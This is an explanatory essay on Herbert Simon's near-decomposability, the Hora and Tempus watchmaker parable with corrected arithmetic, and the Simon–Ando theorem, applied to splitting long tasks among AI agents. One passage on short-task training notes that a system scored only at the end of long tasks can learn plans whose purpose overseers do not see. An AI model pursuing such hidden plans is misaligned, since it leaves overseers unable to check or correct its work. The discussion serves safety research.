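# Near-decomposability and ill-structured problems: Herbert Simon's theory and the division of work among AI systems

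## What Simon claimed about complex systems and problems

A system with many parts is nearly decomposable when the parts fall into groups whose members affect each other strongly, while the groups affect each other only weakly. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist who helped found artificial intelligence, argued from the early 1960s on that a large share of complex systems are nearly decomposable, including living cells and business firms. He also argued that people solve hard problems by dividing them into parts and working on one part at a time, even when a problem is so loosely defined that nobody can say at the start what would count as a solution. Biologists, management scholars and software designers have since taken up near-decomposability, mostly under the name of modularity.

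### From offices to computer programs

Simon began by trying to explain how people inside organisations make decisions, in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). According to Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, economists at that time applied decision theory only to independent agents in markets. This left out people in organisations, because they depend on one another's choices. Simon based his account of administration on their decisions.

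Bounded rationality, the idea Simon is best known for, grew out of this work. It holds that people decide with limited knowledge and limited power to compute. Kaag, in *The Organization of the Organization of Complex Systems*, dates it to a 1955 paper in which Simon replaced the perfectly rational chooser of economics with a "satisficer", someone who looks for an option that is good enough. For example, a builder who needs timber rings suppliers until she finds one whose price and delivery date are acceptable, instead of comparing every supplier in the country.

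Simon thought these limits gave a science of administration something to discover. The 1981 preface, included in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), compares the rational agent of economics to a supremely skilful actor. An audience watching such an actor learns what the part demands but nothing about the actor himself. People's behaviour shows how they themselves work only where they fail to adapt perfectly to their surroundings.

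A solver whose computing power is too limited to handle a whole problem has to break it into manageable pieces, some of which may resemble problems already solved. Egidi and Marengo call such divisions conjectural because the solver is guessing where the problem can be split. Treating the pieces as independent almost always ignores some real dependence between them, which makes the solution worse.

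Simon and James March published *Organizations* in 1958. Egidi and Marengo say that people recognised in this period that dividing labour is a way of solving problems, and that organisations and computer programs both break problems into ever smaller subproblems. Simon was by then writing such programs with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. Their 1958 chess program had separate routines for aims such as king safety and control of the centre, and each routine proposed moves when its aim was relevant to the position. Their General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal and chose a step that would reduce the difference.

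### The texts, 1961 to 2002

Simon and Ando (1961) showed mathematically in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems* that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with one smaller system, which has a single variable for each subsystem. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) applied the idea to biology, physics, social life and problem solving, and left out nearly all the technical detail. Most later writers cite this essay, which began as a talk to the American Philosophical Society in April 1962.

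*The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969 and revised in 1981 and 1996, is a book about things that people design. It grew out of lectures that Simon gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968, and it reprints the 1962 essay as its last chapter. The third edition adds a chapter on rival approaches to complexity, such as chaos theory and genetic algorithms. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) argued that no real boundary separates loosely defined problems from well-defined ones, because a solver works on a loose problem as a changing series of well-defined ones. "The Organization of Complex Systems", published the same year and introduced by Kaag, draws together his earlier work on complexity. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002), published after his death, returns to the question of why organisms are built of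 parts within parts.

Simon considered this line of work more important than its share of his output would suggest. Egidi and Marengo report that, about a year before he died, he told one of them that interdependence and decomposability were more than a supplement to bounded rationality. He saw them as a principle common to all viable organised systems, whether human, biological or artificial.

### The terms, in one building firm

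Take a firm that designs and builds houses. It has a drawing office, a heating department and an accounts department.

The firm is a complex system in Simon's sense because its many parts interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from them. A visitor could interview every employee and still have trouble predicting how long the firm will take to build its next house. Simon allowed that someone with unlimited patience might be able to work out the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction, but doing so is difficult, and in practice people have to study the whole as well.

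The building firm is also a hierarchy, because it consists of departments, which consist of teams, which consist of people. Simon used the word without its usual implication that somebody gives orders. In his sense, a book is a hierarchy of chapters, sections and sentences, and an animal is a hierarchy of organs, tissues and cells. Even in a firm, he said, the chart of bosses and subordinates exists only on paper, and people have many other ties. To find the real groups, he proposed recording who interacts with whom and how often, then looking for dense clusters. These might match the building firm's departments, but they might also show that one heating engineer spends her days with the draughtsmen and so belongs with them for Simon's purposes.

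If the three departments had no effect on each other, the firm would be a decomposable system, and a researcher could study each department alone and lose nothing. Simon's physical example is a thin gas, whose molecules barely affect one another. In any working firm, though, the departments do affect each other. The heating engineers need to know where the walls will stand, and the accountants need the engineers' bills. The firm is a nearly decomposable system if these links between departments are weak, though not negligible, compared with the links inside each department.

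Egidi and Marengo distinguish several meanings of "weak." One department may depend little on another, as when a new type of boiler changes the work of everybody in the heating department but hardly changes the bookkeeping. Effects may travel slowly between departments, so that an engineer's mistake reaches a colleague within the hour but the accounts department only at the end of the month. Links can also be sparse, as when all the engineers deal with each other but only one of them ever speaks to an accountant. Links can be weak in one sense but not in another, since a single link between two departments can carry a decision that changes everything on both sides.

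The strength of such links is called coupling, which is how far a change in one part alters what is true or best in another. Wall thickness and boiler size are strongly coupled, because a house with thin walls loses more heat and so needs a larger boiler. Boiler size and the colour of the front door are not coupled at all.

A module is a part that people design or work on separately and that connects to the rest through a limited interface, which sets out what one module may assume about another. If the drawing office promises the engineers a boiler room of a certain size and a house that loses heat at a certain rate, the engineers can design the heating without seeing the rest of the plans. Many writers use "modular" and "nearly decomposable" as synonyms, but *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* defines modularity more strictly, as full decomposability or almost no interdependence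 between modules. Simon's term allows for links that are too weak to matter today but still matter over a year, and much of the argument about splitting long pieces of work concerns such links.

The remaining terms concern problems. When a client orders a house, the firm's problem space consists of the designs it can consider, from an empty plot to a finished set of drawings, and the moves that lead from one design to another, such as adding a storey or swapping an oil boiler for a gas one. Designing the heating is a subproblem. A decomposition is a particular way of dividing the whole problem into subproblems. One problem has many decompositions, so the firm could split the house by trade, by floor or by room, but some are better than others. A split by room would divide the design of the heating pipes into a dozen pieces, each of which has to fit the others.

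If the client wants the cheapest house from a catalogue, the firm has a well-structured problem, with a definite test for a solution and a problem space that it can search in practice. A client who asks for "a house we will love" gives the firm an ill-structured problem, which lacks some of those features. For Simon, whether a problem is well structured depends partly on the solver's knowledge and computing power, so the same request may be ill-structured for a new firm and close to routine for an established one.

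### Four claims that are easy to run together

Simon's texts make four claims, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

He claimed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, and he supported this with examples from many fields but no count. He admitted that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have this property, and that how few depends on how weak a link must be to count as weak. But he argued that in nature it is rare for every part of a system to depend about equally on almost every other. He noted an exception in the economy, where most industries depend mainly on a few others but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. He first says that at least some kinds of hierarchy are close to nearly decomposable, but in his summary a few pages later he attributes the property to hierarchies in general. His examples support only the more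 cautious claim, since a system can have parts within parts without those parts being weakly connected.

He also argued that such systems should be common because they arise faster. His 1962 essay attributes this speed to stable intermediate forms, partial results that survive when work stops. He illustrates the point with two watchmakers, only one of whom builds in subassemblies that hold together. On this argument, we see hierarchies because, among the possible complex forms, they are the ones that have had time to evolve. Simon (2002) argues instead that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster than others under the usual conditions of mutation and natural selection. The earlier argument concerns how long it takes to put a complex thing together, and the later one concerns how fast a population of such things improves, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. Neither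 gives much reason to expect weak links between the parts of something that was neither assembled in stages nor selected, such as a mathematical question that someone happened to ask.

Simon made a separate claim that nearly decomposable systems are easier to describe and understand, because an observer can study each part alone and then treat the parts as units. In his example, someone studying how two nations deal with each other doesn't need to trace the dealings of each citizen of one with each citizen of the other. He saw that this complicates his claim that such systems are common. If systems without this structure are too complex for our memory and powers of calculation, we may largely fail to notice them, and most of the systems we know about will be nearly decomposable whatever the world is like. Simon left the question open. He thought the world's hierarchic structure was "at least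 half the truth" about why we can understand it, and allowed that it might not be the whole truth.

Finally, he claimed that solvers work on problems in parts. In 1962 he compared a partial result that shows recognisable progress to the watchmaker's stable subassembly, and in 1973 he described an architect who turns one vague task into a series of smaller, clearer ones. Because this claim is about solvers, it can hold even for a problem that is not nearly decomposable. A solver with limited powers will divide a tightly coupled problem too, because it has no other way to begin, and will make mistakes and have to redo work as a result. The fact that firms and laboratories everywhere divide their work therefore shows that they have to, but it is much weaker evidence that the work divides well.

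Simon was careful about carrying his ideas from one field to another. He wrote in 1962 that they might be relevant elsewhere, but that "application would be too strong a term". Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, thinks Simon found similarities that go well beyond metaphor, but adds that scientists who move between disciplines still sometimes settle for superficial ones.

### Why the claims matter for AI

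Some AI safety researchers propose training AI systems only on short tasks. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score, so a system scored only at the end of a long task can learn plans whose purpose its overseers do not see. With short tasks, people can check each piece of work before the next one begins. In one version of the proposal, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, by Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors, training rewards the system for its current step, and an overseer with a longer view judges whether that step is a good one. If a month of engineering or research divides into weakly coupled pieces of an hour or a day, systems trained on short tasks could do most of it, and a developer who accepts the restriction gives up little. If the pieces depend heavily on each other, a system trained on the whole month has an advantage, and a developer who avoids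 such training gives up that advantage and may fall behind competitors. Simon's claim that complex systems are mostly nearly decomposable, if it carries over to tasks, suggests that developers would usually give up little. His claim that solvers work by parts does not support this conclusion, because people divide tightly coupled work as well.

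## Why stable partial assemblies save work

Simon uses a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to argue that systems with parts within parts arise faster than others. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them while they work. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each, then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the subassembly in his hands. Hora prospers, while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

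Simon estimated the difference by supposing that the probability p of an interruption while either man is adding a part is 0.01. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one. But Tempus loses about 100 parts on average at each interruption, 20 times as many as Hora, who loses about five. Tempus also gets through 1,000 parts without a call only about 44 times in a million attempts, whereas Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten, so Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 shows that Tempus takes about 3,600 times as long to make a watch, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

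### The corrected arithmetic

The correct ratio is about half that. A watchmaker needs on average 1/(1 − p) tries to add the last of n parts, and he has to put all the earlier parts together before each try. Applying this to each part in turn gives ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p as the expected number of additions needed to get n parts in a row. With p at 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 additions per watch. Hora needs 10.57 for each assembly, or 1,174 for all 111. Tempus therefore does a little under 2,000 times as much work as Hora.

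Saltzer (1996) published this correction in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer systems course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He credits Nancy Lynch with finding the error in Simon's calculation and Tom Leighton with the method for correcting it. Saltzer says Simon worked out each of his three ratios correctly, but one of them was the wrong ratio to use. Hora loses about five parts when the phone rings. But in nine attempts out of ten it doesn't ring, and he adds all ten parts, so his average attempt takes about 9.6 additions. Simon's product implies that Hora can build a ten-part subassembly with five or six additions, when he needs at least ten.

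The error matters less than the choice of p. The same formula gives very different results for other values:

| Chance of interruption per part | Additions Tempus needs | Additions Hora needs | Tempus's work as a multiple of Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.0002 | 1,107 | 1,111 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 29,857 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | about 1,970 |
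| 0.1 | about 6 × 10^46 | 2,073 | about 3 × 10^43 |

Hora's work hardly changes until interruptions become very common, and nearly all the variation is in Tempus's column. If the phone rings less than about once in 5,000 additions, Tempus is faster, because Hora makes 11 per cent more additions, or 110 per watch, to join his subassemblies. Building in parts therefore saves Hora work only if interruptions would otherwise lose him more than that, on average.

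The size of the subassemblies matters too. Larger ones need fewer joins, but each interruption destroys more work. If Hora could divide his watch however he liked, the best size would roughly triple when interruptions became ten times rarer, from about 14 parts when p is 0.01 to about 45 when p is 0.001.

Work that nobody interrupts may still be worth dividing for other reasons. Saltzer's example is the naming of computers on the internet. Somebody assembles the system of names once, so it doesn't need stable subassemblies, but names such as ginger.lcs.mit.edu are still hierarchical because the hierarchy allows delegation. One authority assigns "edu", the holder of "edu" assigns "mit", and so on, and each can choose a name without checking it against every other computer in the world.

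Simon told the parable to make a point about biology. In a 1955 paper on the origin of life, H. Jacobson had estimated that complex forms would take so long to come together by chance that evolution looked improbable. Simon used the same reasoning but added stable intermediate forms, and got a much shorter time. Because many subassemblies can form at once in nature, he assumed that the time depends on the number of levels in the finished system. The step from large molecules to single cells might then take about as long as the step from single cells to animals. He warned readers not to take the numbers seriously. He said that a constant probability p is unrealistic and probably understates the advantage of building in stages, because a large loose assembly is more likely to break up than a small one.

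### From watches to problems

Simon then applied the parable to problem solving. He described the search for a proof of a difficult theorem as a search through a maze. The solver starts from axioms and known theorems, transforms them by the permitted rules, and checks whether each new expression is closer to the goal. If it is, she continues in that direction, and if not, she tries another. Each sign of progress plays the role of one of Hora's subassemblies.

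Simon's illustration is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries the 10^20 combinations blindly will go through about half of them, or 5 × 10^19, on average before the door opens. At one a second, that would take more than a trillion years. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each. The whole job then takes about 500 tries, or less than nine minutes.

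In a footnote, Simon criticized both examples as models of evolution. The watchmakers' parts always come together in the right order, so the parable gives an "exceedingly conservative" estimate of the savings from building in stages. The safe may greatly overestimate them, because it treats every arrangement as equally probable. The same assumption makes the safe a doubtful model of problem solving. Few solvers start with 10^20 possibilities that all look alike, because, as Simon himself said, they rely on experience as well as on signs of progress, and first try whatever worked on similar problems.

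The two examples also differ in a way that Simon doesn't discuss. Tempus always knows where the next part goes, and his only problem is that he loses the work he has done when he is interrupted. The thief can write down the combinations he has tried, so an interruption loses him nothing, but without the clicks he can't tell whether he is getting closer. A lemma that a mathematician has proved and written down solves both problems, because it is saved and she knows it is right. Many partial results solve only one of them. Untested computer code can be saved in a file, but it may be wrong. A researcher's feeling that an idea is promising is a weak sign of progress, like a faint click, but she can't hand it to a colleague as a finished part.

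### What the watch takes for granted

Hora's watch divides into subassemblies because he designed it that way. Someone who faces a new problem has to find out how it divides, and it may not divide where she would like. A change to the safe shows how much this matters. Suppose the dials are coupled in pairs, so that a click comes only when both dials in a pair are right. Each pair has 10,000 combinations, and the thief needs about 25,000 tries for all five pairs, which is tedious but possible. If a click comes only when five dials are right together, he needs about 10^10 tries, or some 300 years at one a second. The time depends almost entirely on the size of the largest group of dials he must set together.

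The parable leaves out the work of finding good places to divide a system. Saltzer lists this difficulty among the arguments against building in hierarchies, and remarks that Simon's essay contains no such arguments. He says the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands that are equally plausible but wrong.

Hora also knows what he will need, so every subassembly he finishes goes into a watch. In research, a proved lemma is stable, but the theorem may turn out not to need it. Such waste can cancel a modest advantage. When p is 0.001, Tempus needs about 1.5 times as much work per watch as Hora, so if more than about a third of Hora's subassemblies went unused, Tempus would be ahead. That assumes Tempus wastes nothing, which is fair only if someone who keeps the whole watch in view can see which parts belong. But people often give that ability as the reason for not dividing work.

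Most important, Hora can tell a finished subassembly from an unfinished one, because only the finished one holds together when he puts it down. In many other kinds of work, a faulty piece holds together as well as a sound one, and people build on it. *MarkovSim* (2026) reports how often this happened to an AI agent that built computer simulations step by step, checking each step before committing it to the model. In 18 runs, the system made 134 repairs. In 117 of them, the repair stayed inside a single step, because the step's own check had caught the fault before anything else depended on it. The other 17 repairs reached beyond one step, and together they fixed only eight faults, all of which had passed their steps' checks. In four of the eight, the agent's work departed from its plan for the step, and the check was too lax to catch this. In another two, the agent followed its plan, but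 the plan lacked a detail that a later step needed. Comparing the work with the plan could not have caught those two, since the mistake was in how the agent had divided the problem.

These figures are encouraging about checking, but they can include only faults that were eventually found. The damage from an unnoticed fault depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) followed AI agents through more than 10,000 attempts at tasks of varying length and found that success fell roughly geometrically as the tasks got longer. It fell most steeply in a cipher task, where one wrong edit near the start spoils every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards. Success declined more gently in two other families of step-by-step tasks, where an early error doesn't have this effect. A wrong edit in the cipher task is worse than a phone call to Tempus, because he sees that his watch has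 fallen apart and starts again, while the agent continues with the error.

For some problems, engineers can write programs that score partial solutions by how close they are to correct. Where nobody can write such a program, dividing the work still keeps an interruption from destroying finished parts, but it does not protect against errors in them.

### Interruptions for an AI agent

AI agents are also interrupted. The underlying model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed it. Programs crash and connections time out. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that with long-running agents "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Whether an interrupted agent can resume from finished parts, like Hora, or must start over, like Tempus, depends on what its builders have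 arranged to save.

*NORA* (2026), on an agent that does research with spatial data, gives a clear example of Tempus's problem. If the system doesn't save its state, a five-round refinement loop that crashes in the third round has to start over. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar problem in a commercial service. The company's engineers at first put everything an agent needed into one container, a sealed-off environment on a server, and when the container failed, the whole session was lost. They then moved the session record outside the container, so that if the program running the agent crashes, a new copy can read the record and resume from the last event.

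The full record of an old session may not fit in the new session's context window, so some of it has to be left out, often by replacing earlier text with a summary. Anthropic notes that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. The system in *Forage V2* (2026) first tries to salvage whatever a failed agent wrote to disk. If that doesn't work, it starts a replacement agent with a summary of what the failed agent had done. Files on disk are closer to Hora's subassemblies than a summary is, because a summary can omit a dependence that matters.

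Saved work can also be faulty. In an example from *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), an agent editing a document saves an approved version, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check, and then a tool call breaks down. Starting again would repeat the approved work, but the newest save contains the bad edit. The agent should go back to the approved version if the approval still holds. Unlike Hora's subassemblies, saved work can go out of date, and the *NORA* paper suggests treating saved states more than 24 hours old as stale.

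*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, measured how many extra tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) agents used to redo their work after a forced timeout. Agents responsible for half of the job used about 4,500 extra tokens, while an agent responsible for a single subtask used essentially none. This fits Simon's point that little work is lost when the pieces are small. But the agent that did the whole job in one go used slightly fewer tokens than usual, because its timed-out first attempt used none. The study therefore can't show how much is lost when a long piece of work is interrupted near its end, which is when Tempus loses the most.

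Interruptions help some agents. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that a coding agent left to run by itself became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though its software summarised old text to make room. When the experimenters reset the agent every hour, telling it five minutes beforehand to update its memory files, it could work for tens of hours. Such remedies can quickly become outdated. Anthropic had added resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early when its context window was nearly full. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer had this tendency, and the resets were "dead weight".

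### Is there a single p for AI agents?

Agents also fail by making mistakes, and for these failures the closest equivalent of Simon's p is the chance of a fatal mistake per minute of work. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this chance is constant if work is measured by the time a person would need for the task. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

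Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. For every model, the curve indicated that the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The total risk grows roughly as the length of the task to the power 0.6.

If that is right, dividing a task could make things worse. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, and the task is cut into ten equal pieces, each as risky as the opening tenth of the whole. With a constant chance of failure, the agent still has a 50 per cent chance of getting all ten right first time. With a chance that falls as the agent works, it has only about 18 per cent, because every piece starts at the stage where failure is most likely. If someone can spot a failed piece and have the agent redo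 it, each piece takes about 1.2 attempts on average, compared with two for the undivided task. Hora's advantage then remains, but it depends on checking every piece, as the agents in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) do with very small steps.

The evidence that an agent's chance of failure falls during a task is weaker than it looked. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that these curves compare different tasks of different lengths, and that tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's chance of failure is constant within each task, but high in half the tasks and low in the rest. Over longer tasks, its overall success rate will drop steeply at first, as it fails the hard ones, and then level off, because almost all the long tasks it completes are easy. The curve will look as if the risk declines within each task.

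To get round this, Zhao used data on repeated attempts at the same task, published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the chance rises during a task, two successes at one hour are more likely than one at two hours. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly supported a falling chance. For the five most capable models in METR's older dataset, the data supported a rising chance, as one would expect if errors compound. A short piece of a task would then carry less than its proportional share of the whole task's risk. In the newer dataset, the result for the strongest models disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose human completion times had been measured rather than estimated. All of this assumes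 that attempts at a task are independent, which the data can't confirm, and that a longer task is like a shorter one continued. Testing the second assumption would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

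## Fast change inside parts and slow change between them

The parts of an economy, a living cell or a building firm are already connected and keep changing one another, unlike the parts of a watch, which do nothing until Hora joins them. Anyone who wants to study or manage one part alone therefore needs to know how long they can ignore the rest. Economists faced this question whenever they analysed one market or country as if everything outside it stood still. Simon and Ando answered it in 1961 for systems whose parts are only weakly linked.

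### Heat in a building

Their example, which Simon repeated in 1962, is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that insulate badly. If temperatures vary widely across the building at the start, then several hours later the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature.

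Simon described the building with a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every cubicle. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The entry is large if the two cubicles share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they don't touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large entries fall inside square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks is larger than a small number ε. Simon called this a nearly decomposable matrix.

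In a system with such a matrix, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. For example, one room's temperature depends on the average temperature of the next room, but hardly at all on how heat is spread among the next room's cubicles.

### Four cubicles worked through

The smallest useful case has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat passes between the two cubicles in a room at a rate of 1 per hour, so a cubicle ten degrees cooler than its neighbour is at that moment warming by ten degrees an hour. Each cubicle also shares a wall with one cubicle in the other room, and heat passes through that wall at a rate of only 0.01 per hour.

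| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the two in room B at 16 and 6. The building's average is 18 degrees. Room A's average is 7 degrees above that, and room B's is 7 degrees below. In each room, one cubicle is 5 degrees above the room's average and the other is 5 degrees below.

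These differences fade at very different speeds. When two cubicles in a room differ by one degree, the cooler one warms at one degree an hour while the warmer one cools at one degree an hour, so the gap closes at a rate of 2 per hour. By the same reasoning, the gap between the rooms closes at a rate of 0.02 per hour. After t hours the temperature of each cubicle is therefore

18 ± 7e^(−0.02t) ± 5e^(−2t)

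with a plus in the first place for room A, and a plus in the second place for the cubicle that started warmer in its room.

| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 24 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 200 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

After three hours the cubicles in each room are within a few hundredths of a degree of one another, while the temperature gap between the rooms is still 94 per cent of its original size. After 200 hours that gap is down to about 0.3 degrees.

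Someone who treated room A as sealed would expect it to settle at 25 degrees. That prediction is off by 0.4 degrees after three hours, which may not matter, but by 2.7 degrees after a day. By then, a different simplification works because one thermometer in each room gives as much information as four did at the start. Those two readings and the rate of 0.02 are enough to predict the temperature of every cubicle from then on.

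This works because the cubicles in a room have begun to move together. Andrei Rogers (1976), in *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, gives the general rule: variables that always move together can be merged into one without error. He adds that the conditions for merging without error are almost never met in practice. The building above meets them only because every cubicle has the same amount of outer wall. Suppose instead that the only cubicles sharing a wall between the rooms are A2, the cooler one in its room, and B1, the warmer one in its room. At first the heat flowing between the rooms depends on the 4 degrees between these two cubicles, not the 14 degrees between the room averages. But the cubicles in each room even out so quickly that using the averages from the start would misjudge the gap between the rooms by only about 0.05 degrees.

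### The general form

The same calculation applies to any number of parts, and to goods or people as well as heat. The matrix of rates can be written as M = B + εC. B is block-diagonal, so it contains only the links inside parts. C contains the pattern of links between parts, and ε is a small number, 0.01 in the example, that sets how strong those links are.

The theorem is stated in terms of a tolerance, the largest error one is prepared to accept. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) restate it in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*. For any tolerance above zero, there is some strength of coupling and some time T such that, if the links between parts are weaker than that strength, two approximations hold within that tolerance. Up to time T, one can treat each part as cut off from the rest. At all times, one can describe the totals of the parts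 using a small system with a single variable per part. After T, one can also recover the detail inside each part from its total, because the part has settled into a fixed internal profile and only its total still changes. In the building, this profile is an equal temperature in every cubicle. In an economy, it might be the fixed shares of a set of industries that grow or shrink in step.

The two speeds come from the eigenvalues of the matrix. Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which one temperature pattern fades while keeping its shape. The four-cubicle building has four such patterns. A uniform temperature never fades, so its rate is 0. A difference between the rooms fades at 0.02. A difference between the cubicles fades at 2 if it runs the same way in both rooms, and at 2.02 if it runs in opposite ways, because heat crossing the wall then also reduces it a little. If the wall were a perfect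 insulator, each sealed room would keep its own average for ever, and the rates would be 0, 0, 2 and 2. Letting a little heat through the wall raises one of the zeros to 0.02 and barely changes the fast rates. In general there is one slow rate for each part, and the important quantity is the gap between the slow rates and the fast ones. Here the slowest fast rate, 2, is 100 times the slow rate of 0.02. This gap is called a separation of time scales.

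D. J. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, proved the result for Markov chains, which move at random between states with chances that depend only on the present state. Suppose a visitor wanders between the cubicles, usually staying in the same room. After a fairly small number of moves, the chance of finding him in a given cubicle of the room no longer depends on which of its cubicles he started in. After many more moves, it no longer depends on which room he started in either. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, call the pause between these two changes short-term stabilisation and the slow drift after it middle-run evolution. They also use the theorem in reverse, inferring the groups from which values come to move together, whereas Simon and Ando knew the parts and wanted to predict the behaviour.

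Two time scales are enough for a building with rooms and cubicles, but a hierarchy in Simon's sense can have many levels, and each may have its own speed. Yu and colleagues simulated a random walker on a network of 256 points, grouped into sets of 16 inside sets of 64. Over time, the best simple description of the walk changed from single points to sets of 16, then to sets of 64 and finally to the whole network. Simon thought organisations work this way too. He wrote, without offering data, that executives higher up are generally believed to plan further ahead, and that they probably also meet less often and for longer.

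### How weak is weak enough

Simon and Ando's theorem guarantees that some degree of weakness in the links between parts is sufficient, but it doesn't specify how weak they must be. In *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (1962), which brought the result to political scientists, Fisher and Ando explain that this depends on the standard of approximation. The more closely the system must approximate one with no links between parts, the weaker the links must be, and only a demand for exactness rules them out entirely. Meyer and Wessell, who measure the links between two groups as a share of all the links in the system, likewise say that no particular share marks the point at which a system becomes nearly decomposable.

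Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later related the size of the error to ε, the strongest coupling between parts. Truffet, in *Near Complete Decomposability*, notes that the error of Courtois's basic method is at most proportional to ε, so halving the coupling roughly halves the worst error. Courtois also showed how to compute more accurate estimates, with errors that shrink with ε². Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, define the degree of coupling as the largest chance, from any state, of leaving the current part in a single step. They say this is generally below 0.1, and it is 0.001 in the eight-state example that Courtois used.

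Weak links between parts are not enough, because the error also depends on how strong the links within each part are. Suppose someone replaces the thin partitions in both rooms with thick ones, so that heat passes between cubicles at 0.05 per hour, and leaves the wall between the rooms unchanged. A ten-degree difference between cubicles now takes 23 hours to shrink to one degree, and by then the gap between the rooms has closed by more than a third. There is no longer a period when temperatures within each room have nearly evened out but the rooms have not yet affected each other much. Each room now behaves like two rooms, so an observer who wants to use the theorem should divide the building differently.

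Yu and colleagues object that the original theorem sets this condition for the whole system. Every part has to settle before any part exchanges much with the others, so one slow part can spoil the approximation everywhere, and they see little reason to expect large natural networks to be so uniform. Their own version judges each part separately, by how long a random walker stays in it and how much of it the walker explores before leaving. A point may then belong to several parts or to none. In a network of word associations, the word "nature" belonged to five overlapping parts. A heating engineer who works half the week with the draughtsmen would be easier to place under this version than under Simon's, which assigns everybody to exactly one part.

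Weak links can be left out of a short forecast, but in a long one they decide how the totals are shared among the parts. G. W. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found that the long-run state of a weakly coupled system is quite sensitive to small changes in its transition chances. If the wandering visitor leaves room A in one hour out of 100 and leaves room B equally often, he spends half his time in each. If he actually leaves room B in one hour out of 200, he spends two-thirds of his time there, though his chance of leaving has changed by only half a percentage point. The same error in his chance of changing cubicles within a room, which might be 50 per cent, would hardly matter.

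Simon called near-decomposability "a rather strong property for a matrix to possess" and thought that vanishingly few conceivable systems have it. As a rough illustration, suppose a system has 100 parts and a coin toss decides whether the link between each pair is strong or weak. For the system to divide into ten weakly connected groups of ten, all 4,500 links between groups must be weak. Even allowing for every possible way of forming the groups, the chance of this is less than one in 10^1,268. So if such systems are common, something other than chance must produce them, and Simon tried to explain what with his arguments about assembly and evolution.

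### How often people on different parts need to talk

The building suggests a rule for dividing work. Cubicles correspond to individual decisions, and rooms to groups of decisions, each handled by different people. Heat evening out within a room corresponds to colleagues adjusting their choices to one another's until nobody wants to change anything. During this adjustment, people in one room can ignore the other room, and afterward they need only a summary of its decisions. How long they can ignore each other depends on how strongly the rooms are coupled.

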